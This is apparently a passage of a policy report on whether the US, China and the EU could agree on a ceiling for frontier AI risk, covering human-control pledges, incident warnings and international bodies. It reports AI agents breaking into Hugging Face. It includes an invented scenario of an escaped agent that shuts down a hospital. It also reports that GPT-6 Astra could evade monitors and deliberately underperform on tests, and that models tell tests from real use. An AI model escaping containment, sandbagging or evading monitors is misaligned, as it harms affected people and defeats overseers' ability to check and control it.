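Control over military action is much less clear. The first half of Bessent's statement covers "any" military decision, while the second covers only "major" actions. A small drone strike without human approval would break the promise in the first half but perhaps not the one in the second. The word "involved" is also weak. An officer who approves 300 targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved, but has only 12 seconds for each target and decides very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

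Both countries also have military reasons to keep the promise loose. China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents, according to Liao. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the US military, but Congress has not passed them, as Frudd notes.

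Control over an AI system's own behaviour matters as much in a laboratory as on a battlefield. Xi seems to mean this kind of control when he asks that AI always remain under human control. Bessent used similar language on 10 November, when he spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" in prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

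Only this third kind of control could limit frontier AI development. Both governments could keep their promises on nuclear weapons and military action while a company trained a model that nobody could shut down. If the governments took the third kind seriously, they would have to stop a developer that could not show its model would stay under control.

To turn this idea into a ceiling, the governments would need a test. For example, an agent could pass if evaluators fail to get it out of its test environment in a set number of attempts and its developer can shut down every copy within a minute. Neither government has proposed such a test. Without one, each can claim that its companies' models are under human control, and the other cannot easily prove it wrong.

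### An agent that shuts down a hospital

The incident channel deals with the same danger after control has failed. In a speech on 10 November, released by the Treasury, Bessent said the channel was meant to let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working yet. According to the Greek site InfoCom, the White House did not give a start date or specify which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

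Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on cases like an accidental AI attack that closes a hospital. In an example invented here for illustration, an agent that an American company is testing escapes into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The next day it deletes files to make room for its own, the patient records go down, and the hospital turns ambulances away for two days.

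Chinese investigators would see an attack from American servers but could not easily tell whether it came from a company's mistake, a criminal or an American intelligence agency. Beijing would respond very differently to each. A quick message from Washington could identify the company, confirm that the agent was no longer running and list the accounts it had taken over, so the hospital could lock it out.

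The US government can send that message only if it knows about the attack. The company would first have to notice what its agent had done. OpenAI took a week to notice after the Hugging Face attack began, and longer in the Australian case. The company would then have to tell the government, which no comprehensive federal law requires. The state laws would probably cover the attack if a loss of control killed or injured a patient, but perhaps not if the hospital moved everyone safely. California shortens its 15-day reporting deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

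Similarly, if a Chinese company's agent shut down a hospital in Ohio, China's four-hour rule might not help, because the damaged network would be abroad. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments could then agree on when to notify each other.

### Why a warning needs a threshold

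A notification threshold is the point at which one government must warn the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, while Chan suggests serious physical or economic harm. In the hospital case, Triolo's threshold would require a warning on Monday, when the hospital could still disconnect its network, and Chan's would not require one until Tuesday.

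However, the earlier trigger could produce too many messages. Agents may get into many systems without damaging them, and officials who received a message about each one might overlook the one about the hospital. A harm trigger would produce fewer messages, but they would often come too late to prevent the harm. The governments could require early warnings for hospitals, power grids and other critical services, and use the harm trigger for everything else.

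A threshold would also let China infer from a month without warnings that no American incident had crossed it. If one had, Beijing could accuse Washington of breaking its word. Without a threshold, China could not tell whether American agents had stayed contained or Washington had considered their escapes too minor to mention.

Governments may still hesitate to use the channel, because in warning a rival they reveal what a model can do and admit fault. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon.

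Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction would help with blame, since a government can admit an accident more easily than an attack. She also thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command or similar infrastructure.

### Why the threshold is not a ceiling

A notification threshold creates a duty to tell another government about an incident after it happens, but not the duty to stop beforehand that a ceiling would create. In the hospital example, the American company could resume testing as soon as Washington had sent the message. If agents shut down ten hospitals the following year, the United States could still comply by reporting each shutdown.

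The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the two duties in separate agreements. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The following May they agreed to limit the number of missile launchers.

Still, the channel could make a ceiling easier to agree on. Shared incident reports would give governments like A and B some of the data they lacked on how often safeguards fail, although the reports would cover failures short of a catastrophe. Liu Chong's graded levels could then link warnings to a ceiling.

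### The chip controls of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence, but Bessent said it had ordered few. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter.

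These controls already limit another country's frontier AI development by leaving Chinese companies with less computing power for training. But they restrict chips based on the buyer, regardless of how dangerous the model is. A careful Chinese developer gets no more chips than a careless one, so the controls give developers no incentive to be careful.

Bessent says the two countries can compete and manage shared risks at the same time. In his 10 November speech, he called on them to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", but warned that their interests would not always coincide. Ten days later, he told CNBC that the United States had to keep its lead, but that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

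His argument is convincing for the commitments the two countries have made so far, because neither falls behind by keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons or by warning the other about an escaped agent. The Shenzhen meeting also gives him some support, because the leaders discussed AI safety despite the new controls, whereas the argument over chips had dominated the Geneva talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends discussing AI safety and chips in separate meetings, which he told AFP could improve the atmosphere.

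The argument is much weaker for a ceiling, which might require the leading country to slow down. Bessent's remarks suggest the United States would resist doing so. In May he said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, and that Washington would set "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and spread them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Those remarks would do little to reassure a Chinese official who already suspected a trap.

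Bessent also told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", as Frudd quotes him. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, so he was wrong about the best-known attack of 2026. The mistake matters because a government that sees only the other side's models as dangerous has little reason to limit its own.

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. The two militaries have made slow progress on a similar problem. They held two days of talks on crisis communications in early November but had not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

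Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither government appears to have announced plans for AI there, and tariffs and the trade truce that expires on 10 January are likely to take up much of the meeting. But the two governments could announce when the incident channel will open and which incidents each side has to report without settling the chip dispute.

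## Which international body could set and check a ceiling

A shared ceiling requires someone to assess the evidence about what models can do, decide how much risk is too much, and check that developers comply. These tasks can be split between bodies. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from having nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities. For AI, a UN panel has begun to assess evidence and several governments have institutes that test models, but no international body has the job of setting a limit.

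| Task | Main candidates | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | UN scientific panel | Voted against its members | Voted for them | No member state voted against |
| Set a limit | New UN institution, Technology Stability Board | Rejects international control | Supports UN talks, did not sign the 20-country call | Commission signed the call |
| Check compliance | Inspectors like the IAEA's, network of AI safety institutes | In the network | Outside it | In the network |

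### The UN panel and the American vote

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the first, in March, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. It calls on countries to stop using AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights, but does not define "undue". The second, in July, was China's proposal on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. Neither text sets a limit on catastrophic risk, and Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

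On 26 August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. This resolution also passed without a vote. The United States cast the only vote against a different text that day, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

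The Panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI. The Panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks in a yearly report, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They could report that a model makes it much easier to produce a pathogen, but could not tell governments that the resulting risk is too high. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss such findings, but it cannot impose rules.

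The consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026. The United Nations recorded a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China and Russia voted in favour, according to the Inquirer. The EU has no vote of its own, but none of its members opposed the Panel or abstained, and Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the 2025 resolution, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote.

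The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council the previous September that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The Panel has no control over AI, so the vote suggests that Washington objects to a UN role in AI even when it would impose no limits.

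The Panel can work without American approval. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged frontier laboratories to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). But much of the best evidence comes from unpublished tests at American companies, which have no duty to share the results with the UN.

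### Twenty countries ask for an institution

The most specific official request for an international body came from Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to consider founding a body that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. The Finnish president's office published it on 21 September, but Karadeglija dates it to the following day, when Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN.

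It had 22 signatories. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, and the other 21 signatories came from 20 countries, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Eight of those countries are among the EU's 27 members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other twelve were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, and Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* lists Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea among the other absentees at the launch.

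The Call also asks companies for testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it names no thresholds. Even if governments agreed on some, the institution says it would respond to a breach by calling a meeting. States could decide there to make a developer stop, but the text does not commit them to do so.

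Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, went a little further than the text, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026).

China's absence is harder to explain than America's. China's 2023 Initiative supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN, which is close to what the Call requests. Mesazhi reports that Beijing and Washington have both rejected calls to slow down, but the Call does not ask for a slowdown. Beijing may have disliked the demand that independent evaluators get access to models, or preferred the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had just founded in Shanghai. Perhaps nobody asked China in time. Finnish president Alexander Stubb thinks some form of guardrails would be in both countries' interest.

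Stubb personally prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN. According to the Greek news site Enikos, he told Politico that the organisers had left this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. This seems wise given the American vote on the Panel.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability board" outside the UN. It would follow the example of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The United States, China and the EU all belong to the FSB, so a board with the same members would include all three.

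The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors the financial system, recommends standards and reviews whether members follow them. Its charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. It can embarrass a government, as it did in 2011 when it named Libya and Venezuela as non-cooperative, but it cannot fine governments or give orders to banks. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, has the same weakness. In 2014 it rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty.

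Yet the FSB's work affects banks through national regulators. Every year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure could damage the world economy, including American, Chinese and European ones, and their home regulators make them hold extra capital. An AI board could list models above an agreed threshold, and each government would apply stricter rules to its own developers. No foreign official would give an American company orders, which answers part of Washington's objection. However, bank regulators already had the legal power to demand more capital. The United States has no comparable law for frontier models, so American officials could be unable to enforce stricter rules for the models on the board's list.

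Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, has described a more ambitious body than the FSB, which does not inspect banks itself. He said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. A board that tested models would need technical staff, secure computers and access to unreleased products. Someone would also have to decide whether it could block a release or only advise against one.

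Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts in September and met separately with G20 ministers about AI safety. On 3 December he said that "we need to set something up very quickly", but he did not confirm that the board would be created, according to Global News (2026). At that point Canada had not decided who would belong to the board or what it could require.

### The EU's push after the midterms

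The European Commission hopes that Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make a global pact easier. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's tech chief, said Brussels was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen saw working with Congress as a chance to discuss global governance, but expected it to take time.

The G7 includes the closest allies but not China, and the United States takes over its presidency in 2027, so Washington will have the most influence over the agenda. The UN includes everyone, but the American vote on the Panel suggests that Washington would oppose any UN body with more power. The G20 may be the best of the three routes. It includes the United States, China and the EU, it created the FSB, and Britain will chair it in 2027. Støre told Politico that he would be encouraged to see the G7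 and the British G20 presidency take up the task. However, Britain did not sign the Call at its launch, and Trump could block a G20 text because the group works by consensus.

A coalition of civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament has asked EU leaders to back the Canadian board. The Commission already supports joint work with Canada on evaluation and early warning, but this falls short of endorsing a body that could set a ceiling.

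### Who could check compliance

*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reported that Støre compared the institution he wants to the IAEA. The IAEA can account for nuclear material in kilograms, and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. An AI inspector could count the chips in a data centre, but would have to test a model to learn whether it was dangerous, and the model might behave differently during the test. A company can also copy a model's weights, which it can't do with plutonium.

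The nuclear system also puts its strictest checks on countries that do not have the weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI ceiling would need the strictest checks in the two countries that lead in AI. If either broke the limit, it could veto any Security Council response.

Some frontier companies would apparently accept an international body with strong powers. Gizmodo reported that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed an international organisation that would enable coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The US government has not adopted the idea.

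The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, is the closest existing body to a group of inspectors. Its founding members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the American institute had.

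The network helps when governments estimate the same danger differently, as A and B did. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. These are not catastrophic dangers, but institutes that can reproduce each other's results on easy subjects are more likely to do so on hacking. Cooperation may also spread beyond the founders. In November 2026 British and Norwegian ministers committed to explore sharing good practice in testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

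The network cannot require anyone to hand over a model. Its EU member, the AI Office, can legally obtain weights and run tests, but only for models covered by the AI Act, and confidentiality rules limit what it can share. The open letter to EU leaders calls for more capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results, since the AI Act's most demanding duties depend largely on companies' own declarations.

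### Starting without Washington or Beijing

Supporters of a willing group argue that countries ready to act should not wait for the United States and China. The group could agree on tests, share incident reports and offer a finished agreement that either country could join later. It would also have some leverage, because American companies want to sell in Europe and Canada.

In November 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, accepted commitments that their own government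 had not. But Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

A ceiling can reduce risk even if one of the two leading developer countries stays outside, so the objection that it would fail without both is too strong if taken literally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American companies account for 70 per cent of the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, Chinese companies for 25 per cent and everyone else for 5 per cent. If a limit halves the risk from each company it covers, a group that includes neither country cuts the total by 2.5 per cent. Adding the United States raises the cut to 37.5 per cent, even with China outside.

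But this assumes that countries inside the agreement won't react to what a country outside it does. If Chinese companies overtook American ones that were obeying a limit, Washington would be under great pressure to leave. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which more than 120 countries signed in 1997 without the United States, China or Russia, shows how this can happen. It reduced the use of mines for decades, but Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the AI Call, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia.

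A group of willing countries could at first do even less about AI than the mine ban did about mines, because the ban at least covered countries that had mines. Members could restrict what companies sell to them, but they could not control a model that a Californian company uses only internally, or the Chinese original of an open model that anyone can download. The objection seems right about the ceiling itself, which needs both the United States and China to last. But it is a poor reason to delay common tests and incident reports, which are useful with any number of members and would be needed for a ceiling anyway.

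Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks even this effort is a distraction. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement would take years while companies carried on, whereas the EU and the United States could already enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison. He is right about how long an agreement could take. The atomic agency that President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 began work in 1957, and the treaty that gave it a limit to check came into force only in 1970. Enforcing existing law would be faster and might well prevent another Hugging Face. But governments can do that while they negotiate, and none of those laws sets a limit on catastrophic risk.

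## Where the three positions overlap

Governments could start on common tests and incident reports without a new institution if they already accept most of what an agreement would say. The table shows how firmly each government is committed to each element a shared ceiling might include. "Law" means a binding rule on developers, and "official policy" means a government document that guides officials. "Voluntary practice" is something companies do by choice, and "statement only" is a declaration with no rule behind it. "None" means the government does not appear to have taken a position.

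| Element | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Official policy; state law | Official policy | Law |
| Cyberattack | Official policy; state law | Official policy | Law |
| Loss of control | Official policy; state law | Official policy | Law |
| Human control | Official policy for government systems | Official policy | Statement only for frontier models |
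| Incident reports from companies | State law | Law for cybersecurity incidents | Law |
| Incident warnings to other governments | Statement only | Statement only | Statement only |
| Testing before release | Voluntary practice | Law, mainly on content | Law |
| Capability thresholds | Official policy, for hacking | Voluntary practice | Law |
| Numeric limit on catastrophic risk | None | None | None |
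| Outside verification | Voluntary practice at home; rejected for an international body | Statement only | Law |
| Consequences for a breach | State law | Law, mainly on content | Law |

"State law" means California's SB 53, which the New York and Illinois acts will join on 1 January 2027.

The three hazards are the only areas where all three governments have at least an official policy, and the entries don't show how those policies differ. On loss of control, US federal policy amounts to little more than research plans and rules for the government's own systems, while the EU requires developers to assess the risk. Some of the "law" entries are also weaker than the label suggests. For example, the EU's capability threshold is relative to other models.

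None of the three governments has a numeric ceiling for frontier AI risk. None would therefore have to give up its own figure to accept a common one, but none has a figure to propose either.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of these commitments because OpenAI released the model after saying it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI gave that warning on 7 August 2026 and said it would slow Astra's development. It told the White House about the delay voluntarily, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

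On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company placed the model at the "Critical" level of its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can do either of the following:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

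In one test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, first to selected customers. The versions for business users and paying ChatGPT subscribers both block the most advanced hacking functions, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

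US federal rules set no preconditions for this release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the June order gives the government no veto over a launch. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the voluntary review, "But we of course did it." Brockman told reporters that the government had requested no changes. The review framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have made officials object.

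California required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release and to follow its own framework. That framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI judged that the safeguards did. OpenAI had written these criteria itself, as with the risk tiers under the EU Code.

The EU's Code of Practice required a full assessment before release and a report to the AI Office, but OpenAI did not need the Office's permission. Constantin points out that the Commission's power to evaluate a model begins only once the model is on the market. The Commission could have tried to use interim measures to keep Astra off the European market, but it would have struggled to justify even a provisional finding that OpenAI had broken the Act, because the company had delayed the model and publicly described its safeguards.

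European officials have also struggled to get timely access to new models. By May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Access came months later, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier has since said that the EU's cybersecurity agency can test most of the leading models, as Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reported.

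China had no say, because OpenAI does not offer its models there. A Chinese company with an identical model would have had to pass content tests and register any public service, but no binding rule would have blocked the release because of the model's hacking ability. The internet regulator could still have taken the service offline.

Only the US government could realistically have stopped Astra everywhere, and it would have had to improvise, as it did in June with Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI's own limit, not a government's, delayed Astra.

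Henna Virkkunen holds that a company should not sell a system it calls very dangerous. By that standard, Astra arguably should have stayed off the market, though OpenAI could answer that the restricted version is not the dangerous one. According to Taralej's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*, Virkkunen also suspects that some such warnings are marketing, which is another reason not to base a limit on what a company says about its product.

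### What researchers have compared

Several research teams have looked for overlap by sorting passages from policy documents by subject and comparing the results. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) covers 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. The researchers graded agreement on each risk and each approach to governance as strong, moderate or weak, and found strong or moderate agreement on topics including the reliability of AI systems, transparency about how algorithms work, and the need to consult many groups.

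These are useful subjects for a first meeting, but agreeing on them requires few concessions. The researchers also analysed only the areas of strong and moderate overlap, because they wanted topics for dialogue. Their study is therefore a poor guide to how serious the remaining disagreements are.

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) adds the EU and the engineering association IEEE to the comparison. It records 364 coded mentions in its Chinese documents alone, which date from 2017 to 2024. A respondent quoted in its appendix expected the United States to gradually adopt more binding rules in high-risk areas. So far states have done this, but the federal government has made its review of frontier models voluntary.

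*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) used case studies from high-risk sectors to compare how the EU, the United States, Britain and China manage AI risk. It describes the American system as decentralised but flexible, and concludes that China's central control speeds up implementation but limits public transparency. If that is right, China could probably implement a ceiling faster than the others, but foreigners would find it harder to confirm that it had done so.

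All three studies came out before the attack on Hugging Face. They also share a limitation, which is that similar descriptions of a risk don't show that two governments would accept the same limit on it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines four risks of joint safety research. Such research could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, leak sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do harm. The paper assesses these risks for work on verification methods, shared protocols, common infrastructure and model evaluations, and finds verification and protocols the most suitable for cooperation.

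Evaluations are harder to share when they concern weapons. A good test of whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon has to include some of what a weapon-maker needs to know, and no government wants to give that to a rival. The hazards that appear most consistently in the three governments' policies are therefore among the hardest for them to test together. The American hacking benchmark is classified, presumably for a similar reason.

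### A common evidence base

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing the three powers have to a shared description of the risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, with advice from people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It summarises research and does not recommend policies.

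China and the EU backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States did not, though it had backed the first full report in January 2025. Scientists in the United States, such as Stuart Russell, and in China, such as Andrew Yao, still contributed, so the lack of US backing weakens the report's official standing more than its content.

The report found that developers had released some models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also found growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyber operations. Experts disagreed much more about how likely loss of control is. The report appeared in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a new edition might find less disagreement about whether such failures can happen, though not necessarily about whether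 they could become catastrophic.

A negotiator could use the report to show that a danger is real without relying on American or Chinese intelligence. But the evidence cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, and the US government is not obliged to start from a document it declined to back.

### Can overlap support an agreement?

The case for building on this overlap rests on four premises:

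1. The three powers fear the same harms.
2. They mean the same things by the same words.
3. Each can check whether the others comply.
4. Their promises will last.

The first premise is fairly strong for weapons and cyberattacks, since all three governments have policies or laws on both. It is weaker for loss of control, but the positions have moved closer. On 20 November Trump said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super", just before he announced joint guardrails with Xi, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). According to the same report, growing technology outages in the United States led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Dealing with these outages may make him take warnings about AI attacks more seriously. However, governments can fear the same attack and each expect the other side to cause it, which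 gives them a reason to arm as well as to cooperate.

Common meanings are much harder to find. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the incident channel, but neither quotation defines "incident". "Human control" has at least three meanings in the same talks.

Such a term can be unclear even within a single legal system. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

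Numbers can mislead negotiators in the same way. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help in tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is hardly comparable with the 95 per cent refusal rate in the Chinese chatbot standards, because OpenAI's tests covered a different subject and consisted of deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. A negotiator who compared the two figures could wrongly conclude that Astra falls short of the Chinese standard. Governments could solve this problem by agreeing on the test before they discuss the score.

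Some promises are easier to check than others. A government that fails to warn of an attack risks exposure, because the victim may notice it first, as Hugging Face did. A limit on capability is harder to check, and Astra may have made it harder still. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

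That is a serious problem for an inspector, because a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold might be able to make its model fail the test without a foreign government noticing. It also makes good results harder to interpret. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, as OpenAI's other tests also suggest. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a perfect score is less reassuring than it once was.

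The fourth premise is doubtful for any American promise that Congress has not written into law. Beijing may be used to this. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told VOA that the midterms would bring China more uncertainty, "but that uncertainty is not unlimited". Some agreements also depend less on promises lasting. Each side benefits from an incident warning as soon as it arrives, so both have a reason to keep the channel open. Under a ceiling, by contrast, the leading country gives something up now in return for restraint that its rival may have to show years later.

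Even if all four premises were true, a ceiling would also require the United States to prefer a common limit to the lead it expects to keep without one. Smaller agreements do not need all four premises, because governments can exchange warnings before they trust each other or can inspect each other's models.

### Possible agreements, from most to least attainable

This ranking mainly reflects what each agreement would cost the leading country and how much secret information it would expose.

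1. **A joint red line against AI control of nuclear launch.** The United States and China have already promised to keep people in charge of this decision. The EU has no nuclear forces of its own, so France would be the member state that mattered. The red line would be valuable, but it would not restrict any frontier developer.

2. **An exchange on risks and testing methods.** Bessent outlined talks with China on how to evaluate advanced models before release, according to VOA. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that "the low-hanging fruit is this risk conversation". Research on verification would fit here, and the EU could join through the AI Office.

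3. **Incident warnings with an agreed trigger.** Washington and Beijing have accepted the channel but not said which incidents count. They also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported, which could include a trigger. Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, as well as the reporting rules that the United States still lacks at the federal level.

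4. **Common tests before release, with each government responsible for its own companies.** The EU already requires testing, American companies mostly accept it, and China has a system of compulsory tests that it could extend to hacking and weapons. The governments could publish the general method and keep the most sensitive questions secret, although each would then have to trust the other's results.

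5. **A shared capability threshold that triggers safeguards.** Under such a rule, Astra's hacking ability would have made strong safeguards compulsory instead of leaving them to OpenAI's framework. The United States would have to turn a voluntary review into a duty, and China would have to give legal force to something like the Shanghai framework. Both could still let their companies release the model afterwards.

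6. **A threshold at which developers must stop, with outside verification.** This would be a real ceiling. It could have kept Astra off the market if the parties had set it by what the model can do without safeguards. The Trump administration rejects international control, China has not offered to let foreigners inspect its developers, and the leading country would bear most of the cost.

7. **A numeric limit on the probability of catastrophe.** No government has one for AI, and the parties would have to agree on estimates as well as on the limit.

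The fifth agreement is much closer to the fourth than to the sixth, because a company can add the required safeguards and still sell its product. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on the day of Astra's release that shared safety standards and international coordination should be priorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Such support could help with common tests and safeguards, but it is less likely to continue if a company is ordered to withdraw a finished model.

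Reliable verification would probably help most in reaching the sixth agreement, because neither the United States nor China has much reason to stop a developer if it cannot tell whether the other has done the same. Bucknall and colleagues' findings suggest that the two countries could work together on verification at relatively low risk.
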